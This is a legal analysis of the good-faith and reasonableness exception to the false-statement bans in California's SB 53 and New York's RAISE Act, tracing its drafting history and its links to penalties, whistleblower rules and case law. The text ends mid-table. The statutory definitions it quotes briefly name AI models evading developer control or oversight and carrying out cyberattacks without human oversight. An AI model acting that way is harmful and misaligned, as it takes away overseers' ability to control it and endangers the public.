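# Good-faith and reasonableness defenses in California's and New York's frontier AI transparency laws

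## What do the two laws require, and where does the good-faith exception sit?

California and New York have each passed a statute on "frontier" AI, the models that take the most computing power to train. Both statutes require the companies that build these models to report serious incidents to the state and forbid them to make false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest companies must also publish a plan for managing that risk and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025, and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act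 For Frontier AI Models*. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how the final version was changed to follow California's text closely.

Both statutes ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (the statement prohibition). Both exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances (the good-faith exception). The exception is one sentence long, and its effect depends a good deal on the provisions around it.

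### Who the laws cover, and what counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose AI model that learns from a broad data set and that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds that threshold. Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a fast-growing start-up can move into the category on January 1.

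New York's amending bill, *A. 9449*, has the same thresholds but applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

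- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude information already available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

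This definition determines which statements the prohibition covers. A false claim by a developer that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, or that its hiring tool is unbiased, may break another law, but it is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

### What developers must publish

Both statutes require a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which documents its protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. The statutes list the same ten topics for the framework. It must explain how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, what mitigations follow, and how the developer reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of recognised standards and outside assessors, internal governance, incident response, and how the framework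 itself is updated. The last two topics are the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft and the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The legislatures chose the topics that developers must address but let each developer decide what to say about them, including where to set thresholds and which mitigations to apply. The statutes also require each developer to comply with whatever it has written (the compliance duty), which makes a voluntary document binding.

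The transparency report is a separate document, due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include seven items, none of which is a claim about danger: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that AI companies often release with a model.

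A large developer must therefore make the kind of statement that the prohibition covers each time it deploys a significant new model. A smaller developer doesn't have to make such statements, so it risks violating the prohibition only if it chooses to speak about catastrophic risk.

Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who suspects that a redacted report was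 misleading could therefore compare it with the full text.

### The ban on false statements and its exception

California's prohibition on false or misleading statements is in Business and Professions Code § 22757.12(e). Paragraph (1)(A) applies to frontier developers of any size. It bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk that their frontier models pose, or about how they manage it. Paragraph (1)(B) prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. Paragraph (1)(B) does not apply to smaller developers because they have no duty to keep a framework.

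Paragraph (2) exempts a developer's statement from both parts of the ban if it was "made in good faith" and was "reasonable under the circumstances". The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified text of General Business Law § 1421, has the same two-part ban in subdivision 4(a) and the same exception in subdivision 4(b). The only difference in the exception's wording is that New York's ban "shall not apply" to such a statement, while California's "does not apply", which seems to have no legal consequence.

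Suppose a large developer writes in a system card that its new model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons, and that the company ran every test its framework requires before release. Six months later, outside researchers get such help from the model, and it emerges that staff skipped one of the tests. The first claim was a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the second was a false statement about compliance. Each would have to be assessed separately for whether the falsehood was material, whether the company made the statement in good faith, and whether the statement was reasonable given what the company knew or could have found out. The claim about weapons might well be excused if the testing was serious and the researchers' result was surprising. The claim about testing looks much harder to excuse, since the company could have checked its own records.

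The exception matters only for materially false or misleading statements, because a true and complete statement never breaches the ban. The dispute is over which of those statements it protects. The exception requires good faith "and" reasonableness, so it does not cover an honest but careless statement, or a defensible one that the speaker did not believe. Both laws limit the exception to "this subdivision", which contains the ban on false statements. The compliance duty is elsewhere in the section, so on its face the exception does not apply to it.

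Both laws leave "materially", "good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" undefined. Neither limits the ban to published documents, so on a plain reading it covers a blog post, an interview or a confidential filing with a state office as well as a system card.

### Four grounds for a penalty

California's penalty clause is § 22757.15. New York's is § 1427, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) reproduces. Both list four grounds on which a large frontier developer may have to pay:

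1. it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
2. it makes a statement that breaches the statement prohibition;
3. it fails to report an incident;
4. it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Of the four grounds for a penalty in California's law, only the one for forbidden statements refers back to the subdivision that contains the good-faith exception. Summaries of the law sometimes omit the fourth ground, breach of the framework. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for instance, lists only missing documents, false statements about compliance and unreported incidents. A reader who relied on that list would overestimate how much of the law the exception covers.

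California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". New York's cap is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for each later one, so three violations could cost up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. In both states the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but neither statute lists factors for measuring severity or specifies whether a false sentence repeated in five documents is one violation or five.

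Each state's attorney general enforces its law. In California, only the attorney general may recover these penalties, and New York's statute expressly rules out a private right of action. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. There is little enforcement history so far. State attorneys general who have acted over AI harms have generally used broader consumer protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

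### The gap for smaller developers

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. A company that has trained a frontier model and earned $400 million last year breaks the law if it lies about the model's dangers, but it owes no civil penalty under either statute. Neither statute provides for an injunction against the statement. The same gap exists for the basic transparency report and the incident reports, which smaller developers must also produce.

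Neither law lets the state fine a developer below the revenue line, even when the good-faith exception doesn't apply. For these companies, the exception determines only whether they have broken the law. A breach could still matter under other statutes, whose duties both laws leave intact, and in California it can support a protected report by an employee.

### The two texts side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
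|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Statement prohibition | § 22757.12(e)(1) | § 1421(4)(a) |
| Good-faith exception | § 22757.12(e)(2) | § 1421(4)(b) |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
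| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Rulemaking | Narrow power over federal equivalents for incident reporting | General power to implement the statute |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Employee protections in the same act | Yes | None |

The words "in detail" may matter for the rules on false statements as well as for those on frameworks. A company with a vague framework can truthfully say it followed it, because the framework required so little. A detailed framework gives an attorney general more statements to compare with the company's conduct. Nobody has yet decided how much detail is enough.

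In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the act within the Department of Financial Services, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, and may adopt rules to implement any of the act's provisions. That power seems wide enough for a rule on what makes a statement reasonable, though a court would ultimately decide whether such a rule fits the statute. In California, the courts or an amendment will have to settle what the exception means.

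DIGIT also collects disclosure statements that list large developers' owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that does not correct false information in its statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that penalty.

California's law may change soon, though a September 2026 act on independent verification of AI systems leaves SB 53's wording unchanged and instead adds a chapter to the Government Code (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). On November 18, Newsom released recommendations for state-set safety standards and mandatory independent testing (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). They were still proposals in early December, when he was planning an order to help agencies carry out new AI rules faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

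### The good faith of employees is a different matter

SB 53 also uses "good faith" in its employee protections, where it describes the employee's belief rather than the developer's. The protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under Labor Code § 1107.1(e), a large frontier developer must give them an anonymous internal channel. An employee may use it to report information if the employee "believes in good faith" that the information points to a specific and substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk, or to a violation of the act. Under § 1107.1(a), no frontier developer of any size may retaliate against an employee who takes such information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it points to such a danger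 or violation.

An employee therefore needs only good faith to use the internal reporting channel, and only reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. A developer needs both good faith and reasonableness for the exception to lift the prohibition.

The whistleblower protection and the good-faith exception can both apply in the same dispute. A safety engineer may have reasonable cause to tell the attorney general that a system card understates a danger, even if the company turns out to have written the card honestly and on reasonable grounds. The engineer is still protected, because the protection depends on what the engineer had cause to believe, not on whether the company broke the law. New York's act has no counterpart to these whistleblower provisions, although the state's attorney general issued an alert in September 2026 urging AI workers to report dangerous and potentially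 illegal activity, according to Legal 500.

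## How did the exception get into the laws?

Both states added the good-faith exception late. California's legislators added it in September 2025, less than two weeks before their final votes on SB 53. New York adopted it in March 2026, when it rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's text. Earlier drafts had handled honest mistakes in other ways: California's made the size of the penalty depend on what the developer knew, and New York's banned only statements the developer knew were false or misleading.

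### A ban with no exception

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended disclosure backed by outside checks. Wiener amended SB 53 on July 8, 2025 to put much of that report into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out the July 8 text and the committee's changes to it.

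The July 8 text prohibited a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. A developer that made a materially false statement after testing its model carefully would still have broken the law. Its state of mind would have affected only the penalty. The draft set one maximum for ordinary violations and another for "willful or reckless" ones, but left both amounts blank.

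An attorney general had the least to prove under this version and could have sought a penalty by showing that a statement was false or misleading and that it was material. This version was harsh on developers because it treated a well-supported judgment as a violation if it later proved wrong.

### Penalties that depended on knowledge

The committee filled in the blanks on July 16. Its amendments sorted violations by whether the developer acted knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk:

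| | No such risk created | Such a risk created |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation | Up to $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million for the first, up to $10 million for any later one |

The 30 days ran from the attorney general's notice, and a developer that fixed the problem in time owed nothing. A missing or late document counted as cured once the developer published it. The draft had no such rule for false statements, though a prompt public correction would presumably have been enough. It also left "knowing" undefined, so a court would have had to decide whether the developer had to know only that its statement was false or also that making it broke the law.

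If a developer had wrongly but honestly claimed that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, that would have been an unknowing violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, or $100,000 if the claim endangered anyone. The maximum would have been the same whether the developer had tested the model for months or hardly at all. The tiers treated honest developers differently from dishonest ones but, unlike the present exception, took no account of how careful a developer had been.

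The committee also widened the ban to cover statements about a developer's implementation of, or compliance with, its safety and security protocol, the earlier name for the frontier AI framework. The attorney general can more easily prove that such statements are false, since a company's records should show whether it ran a test it claimed to have run.

To check such claims, the committee added yearly audits by independent firms, starting in 2030 to give a market for AI auditing time to develop. Each auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to the necessary materials and keep the report for five years. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing.

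The draft prohibited auditors from "knowingly" including a material misrepresentation in their reports, but its rule on developers' statements did not include that word. Since both rules were in the same bill, the drafters probably left it out on purpose.

### What industry groups asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In July they complained that the ban on false statements lacked an intent standard. They wanted it to cover only statements made "intentionally", which they defined as having a conscious objective to cause a result, or at least "intentionally or recklessly". Under their preferred wording, the attorney general would have had to show that a developer set out to mislead, and showing that it knew a statement was false might not have been enough.

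In the same letter, the groups asked for at least 60 days to cure a violation and for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply" rather than paperwork errors. They also objected to describing tests and safeguards in detail, because a developer might then have to keep using a published safeguard after finding a better one. Another trade association, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, arguing that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague enough to penalize developers who were acting responsibly.

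Three of the groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote again in September. They argued that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They repeated their requests for a 60-day cure period and a focus on material failures, and the Legislature granted neither.

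The exception more likely came from the July request for an intent standard than from the September letter's phrase about good-faith developers. The letter discusses the text of September 5, which already contained the exception, and it complains about paperwork errors, which the exception doesn't excuse. The committee printed only part of the letter. That part doesn't repeat the July request, which may mean that the exception had largely met the groups' concern.

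### The September amendments

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the bill up again on September 11, its new analysis, also titled *SB 53*, listed the changes that legislators had made since July "to address opposition concerns". They had exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. They had also removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the tiers and the 30-day cure period with a single penalty that depends on the severity of the violation.

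The lower maximum helped only developers that knowingly endangered people and had done so before, since the $10 million figure had applied only to them. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was $1 million in both versions, and the maximum for every other violation rose. In July, a careless but honest false statement that endangered nobody carried a penalty of at most $10,000, or nothing if it was a first violation and the developer cured it in time. In September, the maximum for the same statement was $1 million, with no right to cure.

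The attorney general therefore lost the heaviest penalty for repeat offenders and the power to penalize a false statement that was both honest and reasonable. In return, it could seek up to $1 million for a careless statement without proving that the developer knew it was false. How often this will help the attorney general depends partly on who has to prove good faith.

Other amendments removed evidence that would have helped in judging whether a statement was reasonable. The July draft required a developer to publish its reasoning for deploying a model and to explain why the information it had gathered led to its stated results. The September text required only the summaries that are now in the law. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who learned that a system card was false lost the protection the July draft had offered. An attorney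 general can still ask for internal documents in an investigation, but only after suspecting a violation.

### When "comply with" entered the bill

Legislators made the framework duty stricter while they softened the ban on false statements. The July drafts required a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its protocol, but did not expressly require the developer to comply with it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, evidently thought that they did. She said on July 16 that developers would publish their own protocols "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

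The September 2 text of the bill added the words "comply with" to the duty. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 17 text, summarizes the duty as "implement, publish, and update". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 text, describes it as "write, implement, comply with" and publish. The California Legislature's analysis of the September 5 text keeps those words and applies them to the renamed frontier AI framework.

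This change helped the attorney general. A developer might have argued that it had "implemented" a protocol by setting up the right teams and procedures, even if it skipped a step for one model. That argument is much weaker against a duty to comply. But legislators reduced this benefit by also relaxing what the document had to contain. The July text required it to describe the developer's practices "in specific detail", whereas the September 5 text required only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

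The date the exception was added is less certain. It is in the September 5 text and could have been added then or on September 2. The floor analysis of the September 2 text doesn't mention it, but that doesn't settle the date, because the analysis of the September 5 text doesn't mention it either.

### Who proposed the exception

None of the committee or floor analyses identifies who proposed the exception. Adam Billen, who testified for the bill on September 11, gave the fullest account of where the last amendments came from. He said they resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. He was describing the whole round of amendments, so his testimony doesn't show which side wanted this clause.

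Legislators had little time to discuss the exception in public. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly amended the bill on September 5 and sent it back to the committee on September 8. The committee approved it on September 11, the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 on September 13.

The exception was most plausibly a compromise. Industry groups wanted a ban limited to intentional or reckless falsehoods, the July drafts covered every material falsehood, and the final text fell in between. But the analyses don't explain why the negotiators chose "good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" over the words industry had proposed, or what mistakes they had in mind.

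That matters because California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear, and these offer little help. The September 11 analysis describes the exception in two ways. In one place the exception "exempts" certain statements from the ban, and in another it excludes them from what counts as a "materially false or misleading statement." The first description suggests that good faith is a defense the developer must prove, while the second suggests that its absence is part of the violation.

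### New York gives up "knowingly"

New York's legislators had chosen a different rule in the RAISE Act they passed in 2025. It prohibited a large developer from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or regarding the documents the act required. The act had no separate good-faith exception and little need for one, since a developer that believed its statement was true did not knowingly make a false one.

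Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would revise it. This is common in New York, where a governor and legislators often agree on changes to a bill and pass them afterwards as a "chapter amendment". The March 2026 amendment replaced the "knowingly" rule with California's ban and California's exception. The effect is easiest to see by comparing how each version treats a materially false statement about catastrophic risk in a required document:

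| What the developer believed | California, July 2025 drafts | Industry's fallback request | New York, 2025 bill | Both laws now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the statement was false | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Was reckless about whether it was true | Banned | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Believed it, but carelessly | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Believed it, on reasonable grounds | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

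On this point, the final New York law is stricter than the 2025 bill. The attorney general no longer has to prove what a company's staff knew, which usually takes internal messages or a witness. The 2025 bill would have excused a developer that honestly published a false claim after testing that no competent evaluator would have relied on, but the current law does not. A court is also likely to notice that the Legislature removed the word "knowingly", which makes it hard for a developer to argue that the state must still prove knowledge.

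The amendment also removed a limit on which statements the ban covers. The 2025 bill covered only statements in or about required documents, so it would not have covered a chief executive's false assurance in an interview if the assurance was unrelated to those documents.

New York's current text weakens enforcement in two ways compared with the 2025 bill. First, it no longer expressly covers omissions. Leaving a bad test result out of a system card can still make the rest of the card misleading, but the attorney general now has to identify a statement that the omission distorted. Second, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

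## What do "good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" each demand?

The good-faith exception matters only if a statement is materially false or misleading, and it requires both honesty and reasonableness. Neither law defines "good faith" or "reasonable under the circumstances," and no court appears to have interpreted these terms in either law yet, so the best guides are the rest of each statute and older laws with similar wording.

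### When a mistake is material

In other fields, courts usually treat a fact as material if it would have mattered to a reasonable person making a decision. The US Supreme Court used a test of this kind in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), where the reasonable person was a shareholder deciding how to vote.

The AI laws require a different reasonable person, because they don't exist to protect shareholders. California's Legislature found that mandatory reporting was necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. The reasonable person is therefore probably an official, a customer or a member of the public who wants to know how dangerous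 a model is. A wrong test score could matter a great deal to a biosecurity official without affecting the company's share price.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 percent on a virology test. If the system card reports 41 percent and the real score was 43, the mistake is probably immaterial. If the card reports 58 percent and the real score was 61, the mistake is only slightly larger, but it hides the fact that the model needed the extra safeguards.

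Materiality is harder to judge when the probability of harm is small. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court weighed the likelihood of an uncertain event against the size of its effects. Under that approach, a fact that slightly raises the chance of thousands of deaths could easily be material. A developer would reply that both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the legislatures chose to exclude remote dangers. A court would have to decide how small a risk can be before a false statement about it stops being material.

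### Half-truths and silence

A statement can mislead people even if every word of it is true. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), although that case concerned federal securities law. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids such as No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent.

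An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that a federal regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The lower court accepted that failing to disclose it could support a claim for misleading investors, even if the omission didn't make any statement misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the anti-fraud rule Moab relied on covers half-truths, which leave out a qualification the listener needs, but not pure omissions, where the speaker doesn't address the subject at all. Justice Sotomayor's example was a child who has eaten a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

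A system card contains a half-truth if it reports that a model could not complete two tests related to biological weapons but omits a third that it completed. A card that never mentions biological weapons is silent on the subject.

California and New York courts don't have to follow *Macquarie* when interpreting their own statutes, but its reasoning fits these laws well because both ban misleading statements and don't mention omissions. An attorney general might argue that readers know a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments, so they take a card with no bad results to mean there weren't any. Moab made a similar argument, and the Court rejected it because it would have turned every missing disclosure into a misleading statement.

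An attorney general can still seek a penalty if a large developer's transparency report lacks the required summaries, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that penalty. If a report leaves out an important result, an attorney general may therefore prefer to argue that the report is incomplete rather than misleading, since good faith would not be a defense. The developer could reply that the laws require only summaries, which don't have to mention every test.

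The Court expressly declined to decide when a statement becomes a half-truth. That question will matter for system cards, because any summary leaves out most of what the company's staff did and saw.

### The two tests together

Good faith depends on what the speaker honestly believed, while reasonableness depends on whether a careful developer with the same information could have made the statement. California courts already separate the two in criminal law, where a defendant who claims self-defense needs an "honest and reasonable belief" that someone was about to injure him. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Loza* (2025) explains that the defendant must have actually held the belief and that it must have been objectively reasonable.

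Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. This weighs against reading "good faith" broadly enough to include some degree of care, because the words "reasonable under the circumstances" would then add very little.

Good faith should also cover the impression a statement gives. If the card's author left out the third test so that readers would think the model was harmless, she did not act in good faith, even if she believed every sentence in the card.

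In each example below, a developer has stated that its model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons, and the statement turns out to be materially false.

| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | The company tested the model thoroughly, and outside biologists checked the work. Months later, researchers got such help from the model with a new prompting technique. *Exempt.* | The company believed its claim, but it had only asked the model twenty simple questions in English. *Not exempt.* |
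| **Dishonest** | Thorough tests supported the claim, but the executive who approved it privately believed that it was false, and she was right. *Not exempt.* | Staff watched the model give such help, and the company published the claim anyway. *Not exempt.* |

Cases like the executive's will probably be rare. If she had a good reason for her belief, such as a warning from a colleague, that reason was one of the circumstances and may well have made the claim unreasonable too. If she had only a hunch, the attorney general might never find out about it. Most disputes will therefore probably be about whether the claim was reasonable. Evidence about honesty will still matter because it shows what the company knew, and because a court may doubt that anyone sincerely believed a claim with almost no evidence for it.

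### What counts as a circumstance

Both laws exempt a statement that "was" reasonable. The past tense suggests that a court should judge the statement by what the developer knew or could have found out when making it. A later discovery doesn't make an earlier statement unreasonable, though it may prompt an attorney general to ask why the developer hadn't made the same discovery.

The statement itself has to be reasonable, so its wording matters as well as the evidence behind it. A week of testing might justify saying "our tests did not find this ability" but not "the model does not have this ability". The setting probably matters too, because a chief executive answering an unexpected question in an interview has less chance to check details than someone writing a system card.

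A claim may also need more support when the danger is greater. California's Legislature wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and New York's Legislature adopted the same words. The passage concerns how companies develop and deploy models, so it doesn't directly govern what they may say. A court could still use it to require stronger evidence for a claim about weapons that might kill thousands than for one about a less dangerous capability.

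Commercial pressure is a weaker excuse. A developer might say it tested a model for only three days because a competitor was about to release one. But the developer chose its own release date, and it could have published a more cautious statement that three days of testing supported. Disagreement among scientists is a more serious difficulty, because careful developers may draw different conclusions from the same results.

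### Whose state of mind counts

Suppose a company's safety team discovers on Monday that a new model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. On Wednesday, the system card's author, who hasn't heard about this, publishes a claim that the model gives no such help. The author was honest, but it isn't obvious that the company was.

Both laws ban certain statements by a "frontier developer", which in practice means a company, and New York's definition of a "person" expressly includes corporations. The exception covers a statement "made in good faith" but doesn't specify whose good faith counts. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), where a bankruptcy statute referred to money obtained by fraud without specifying who had to commit it. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court held that a woman who was liable for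 her partner's fraud could not escape the debt through bankruptcy, even though she hadn't known about the fraud. The parallel is loose because the case was about a debt rather than a penalty for speech.

A developer would want a court to consider only the people responsible for the statement. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, offers some support. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, and articles in its own files contradicted it. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the newspaper knew about the errors, because the plaintiff had to show what the staff responsible for publishing the advertisement knew. But the Court was applying a constitutional rule that protects criticism of public officials, and a company describing its own product has a weaker claim to that protection.

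To show what a company knew, an attorney general would rely on the ordinary rules that attribute employees' knowledge to their employer. Under California Civil Code § 2332, a principal is treated as having notice of anything its agent has notice of and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to tell it. A safety team that finds a dangerous capability plainly ought to tell whoever is writing the system card. New York courts generally presume that a company knows what its employees learn in the course of their work.

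Even under these rules, a court could accept that the company had notice of the Monday discovery and still conclude that nobody had lied. But the company would probably lose the exception, because its statement also had to be reasonable. A careful company would have asked its safety team before publishing a claim about the team's subject. The company's best answer would be that it did ask, and that the team made the discovery too late to stop publication. It could not give that answer if managers had kept the safety team out of the drafting. If they did so to avoid hearing bad news, their own good faith would be in doubt.

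Other parts of the laws make it harder to plead ignorance. A large developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. In California, a large developer must also send monthly updates on its investigation to any employee who reports a danger through the anonymous internal channel, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a summary of the act, adds that the company must brief its officers and directors every quarter. A director can't easily claim ignorance of a danger covered in a briefing they attended. But a warning could take up to three months to reach the board, and the company might release the model in the meantime.

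### Similar rules in wage law

Several older rules combine good faith with reasonableness, and courts have issued useful decisions on two from wage law. Under the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, an employer that underpays its workers normally owes the missing wages plus an equal amount in damages. 29 U.S.C. § 260 lets a court reduce or refuse those extra damages if the employer acted "in good faith" and had "reasonable grounds for believing" that it wasn't violating the act.

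In *Herman v. RSR Security Services* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that an employer meets this standard only if it took active steps to learn what the wage law required and then acted on what it learned. Showing that it never suspected a problem isn't enough. If a court applied the same idea to an AI developer, the developer would have to show that it had looked for evidence against its claim. A developer that had no such evidence because it had hardly tested its model would fail.

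California's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services* (2024). According to Midpage's case summary, *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services, Inc* (2024), the employer, Spectrum, had not paid the extra wages that California requires for missed meal breaks and had not listed them on its wage statements. The trial court decided that Spectrum's failure to pay was not "willful", because the company had a good-faith legal argument, but that its failure to list the wages was "knowing and intentional". California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Good Faith Belief Defense for Certain Wage Statement* (2024) explains that the Court of Appeal rejected the second conclusion because Spectrum had believed in good faith that it was complying.

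The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal. It held that an employer's "objectively reasonable, good faith belief" that its wage statements were adequate rules out the penalties, which can reach $4,000 per employee, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Supreme Court Confirms There is a Good Faith Defense to Wage* (2024). But Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a guide for employers, notes that a belief is not reasonable if it is clearly erroneous or if the employer had no excuse for failing to find out what the law required.

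*Naranjo* may help developers less than its wording suggests. ArentFox Schiff's *In a Rare Win for Employers, the California Supreme Court Holds That* describes the holding as an interpretation of "knowingly and intentionally", and neither AI law contains those words. *Naranjo* and § 260 also concern mistakes about the law, but developers will more often be mistaken about what their models can do.

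The closest match is a false statement about compliance. Suppose a framework requires "expert review" before deployment, and the company announces that it complied after its own scientists reviewed the model. If a court later decides that the phrase meant outside experts, the company made a false statement because it misread its own framework. *Naranjo* would support excusing the company if its reading was defensible, but not if it had never checked what the framework required. A court might also be less forgiving than in *Naranjo*, where the Legislature had written the unclear rule, because the company wrote the framework itself and could have made it clearer.

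### Similar rules for company disclosures

The other two rules are closer to the AI laws because they deal with what companies tell the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 175 protects certain forecasts in companies' official filings, such as projections of revenue. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions and protects them when they make certain mistakes.

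| | What the rule protects | The condition | What the company avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 175 | Forecasts and similar statements | Not "made or reaffirmed without a reasonable basis" or disclosed "other than in good faith" | Treatment of the statement as fraudulent |
| SB 253 | Misstatements about emissions from suppliers, customers and other outside sources | "made with a reasonable basis and disclosed in good faith" | An administrative penalty |
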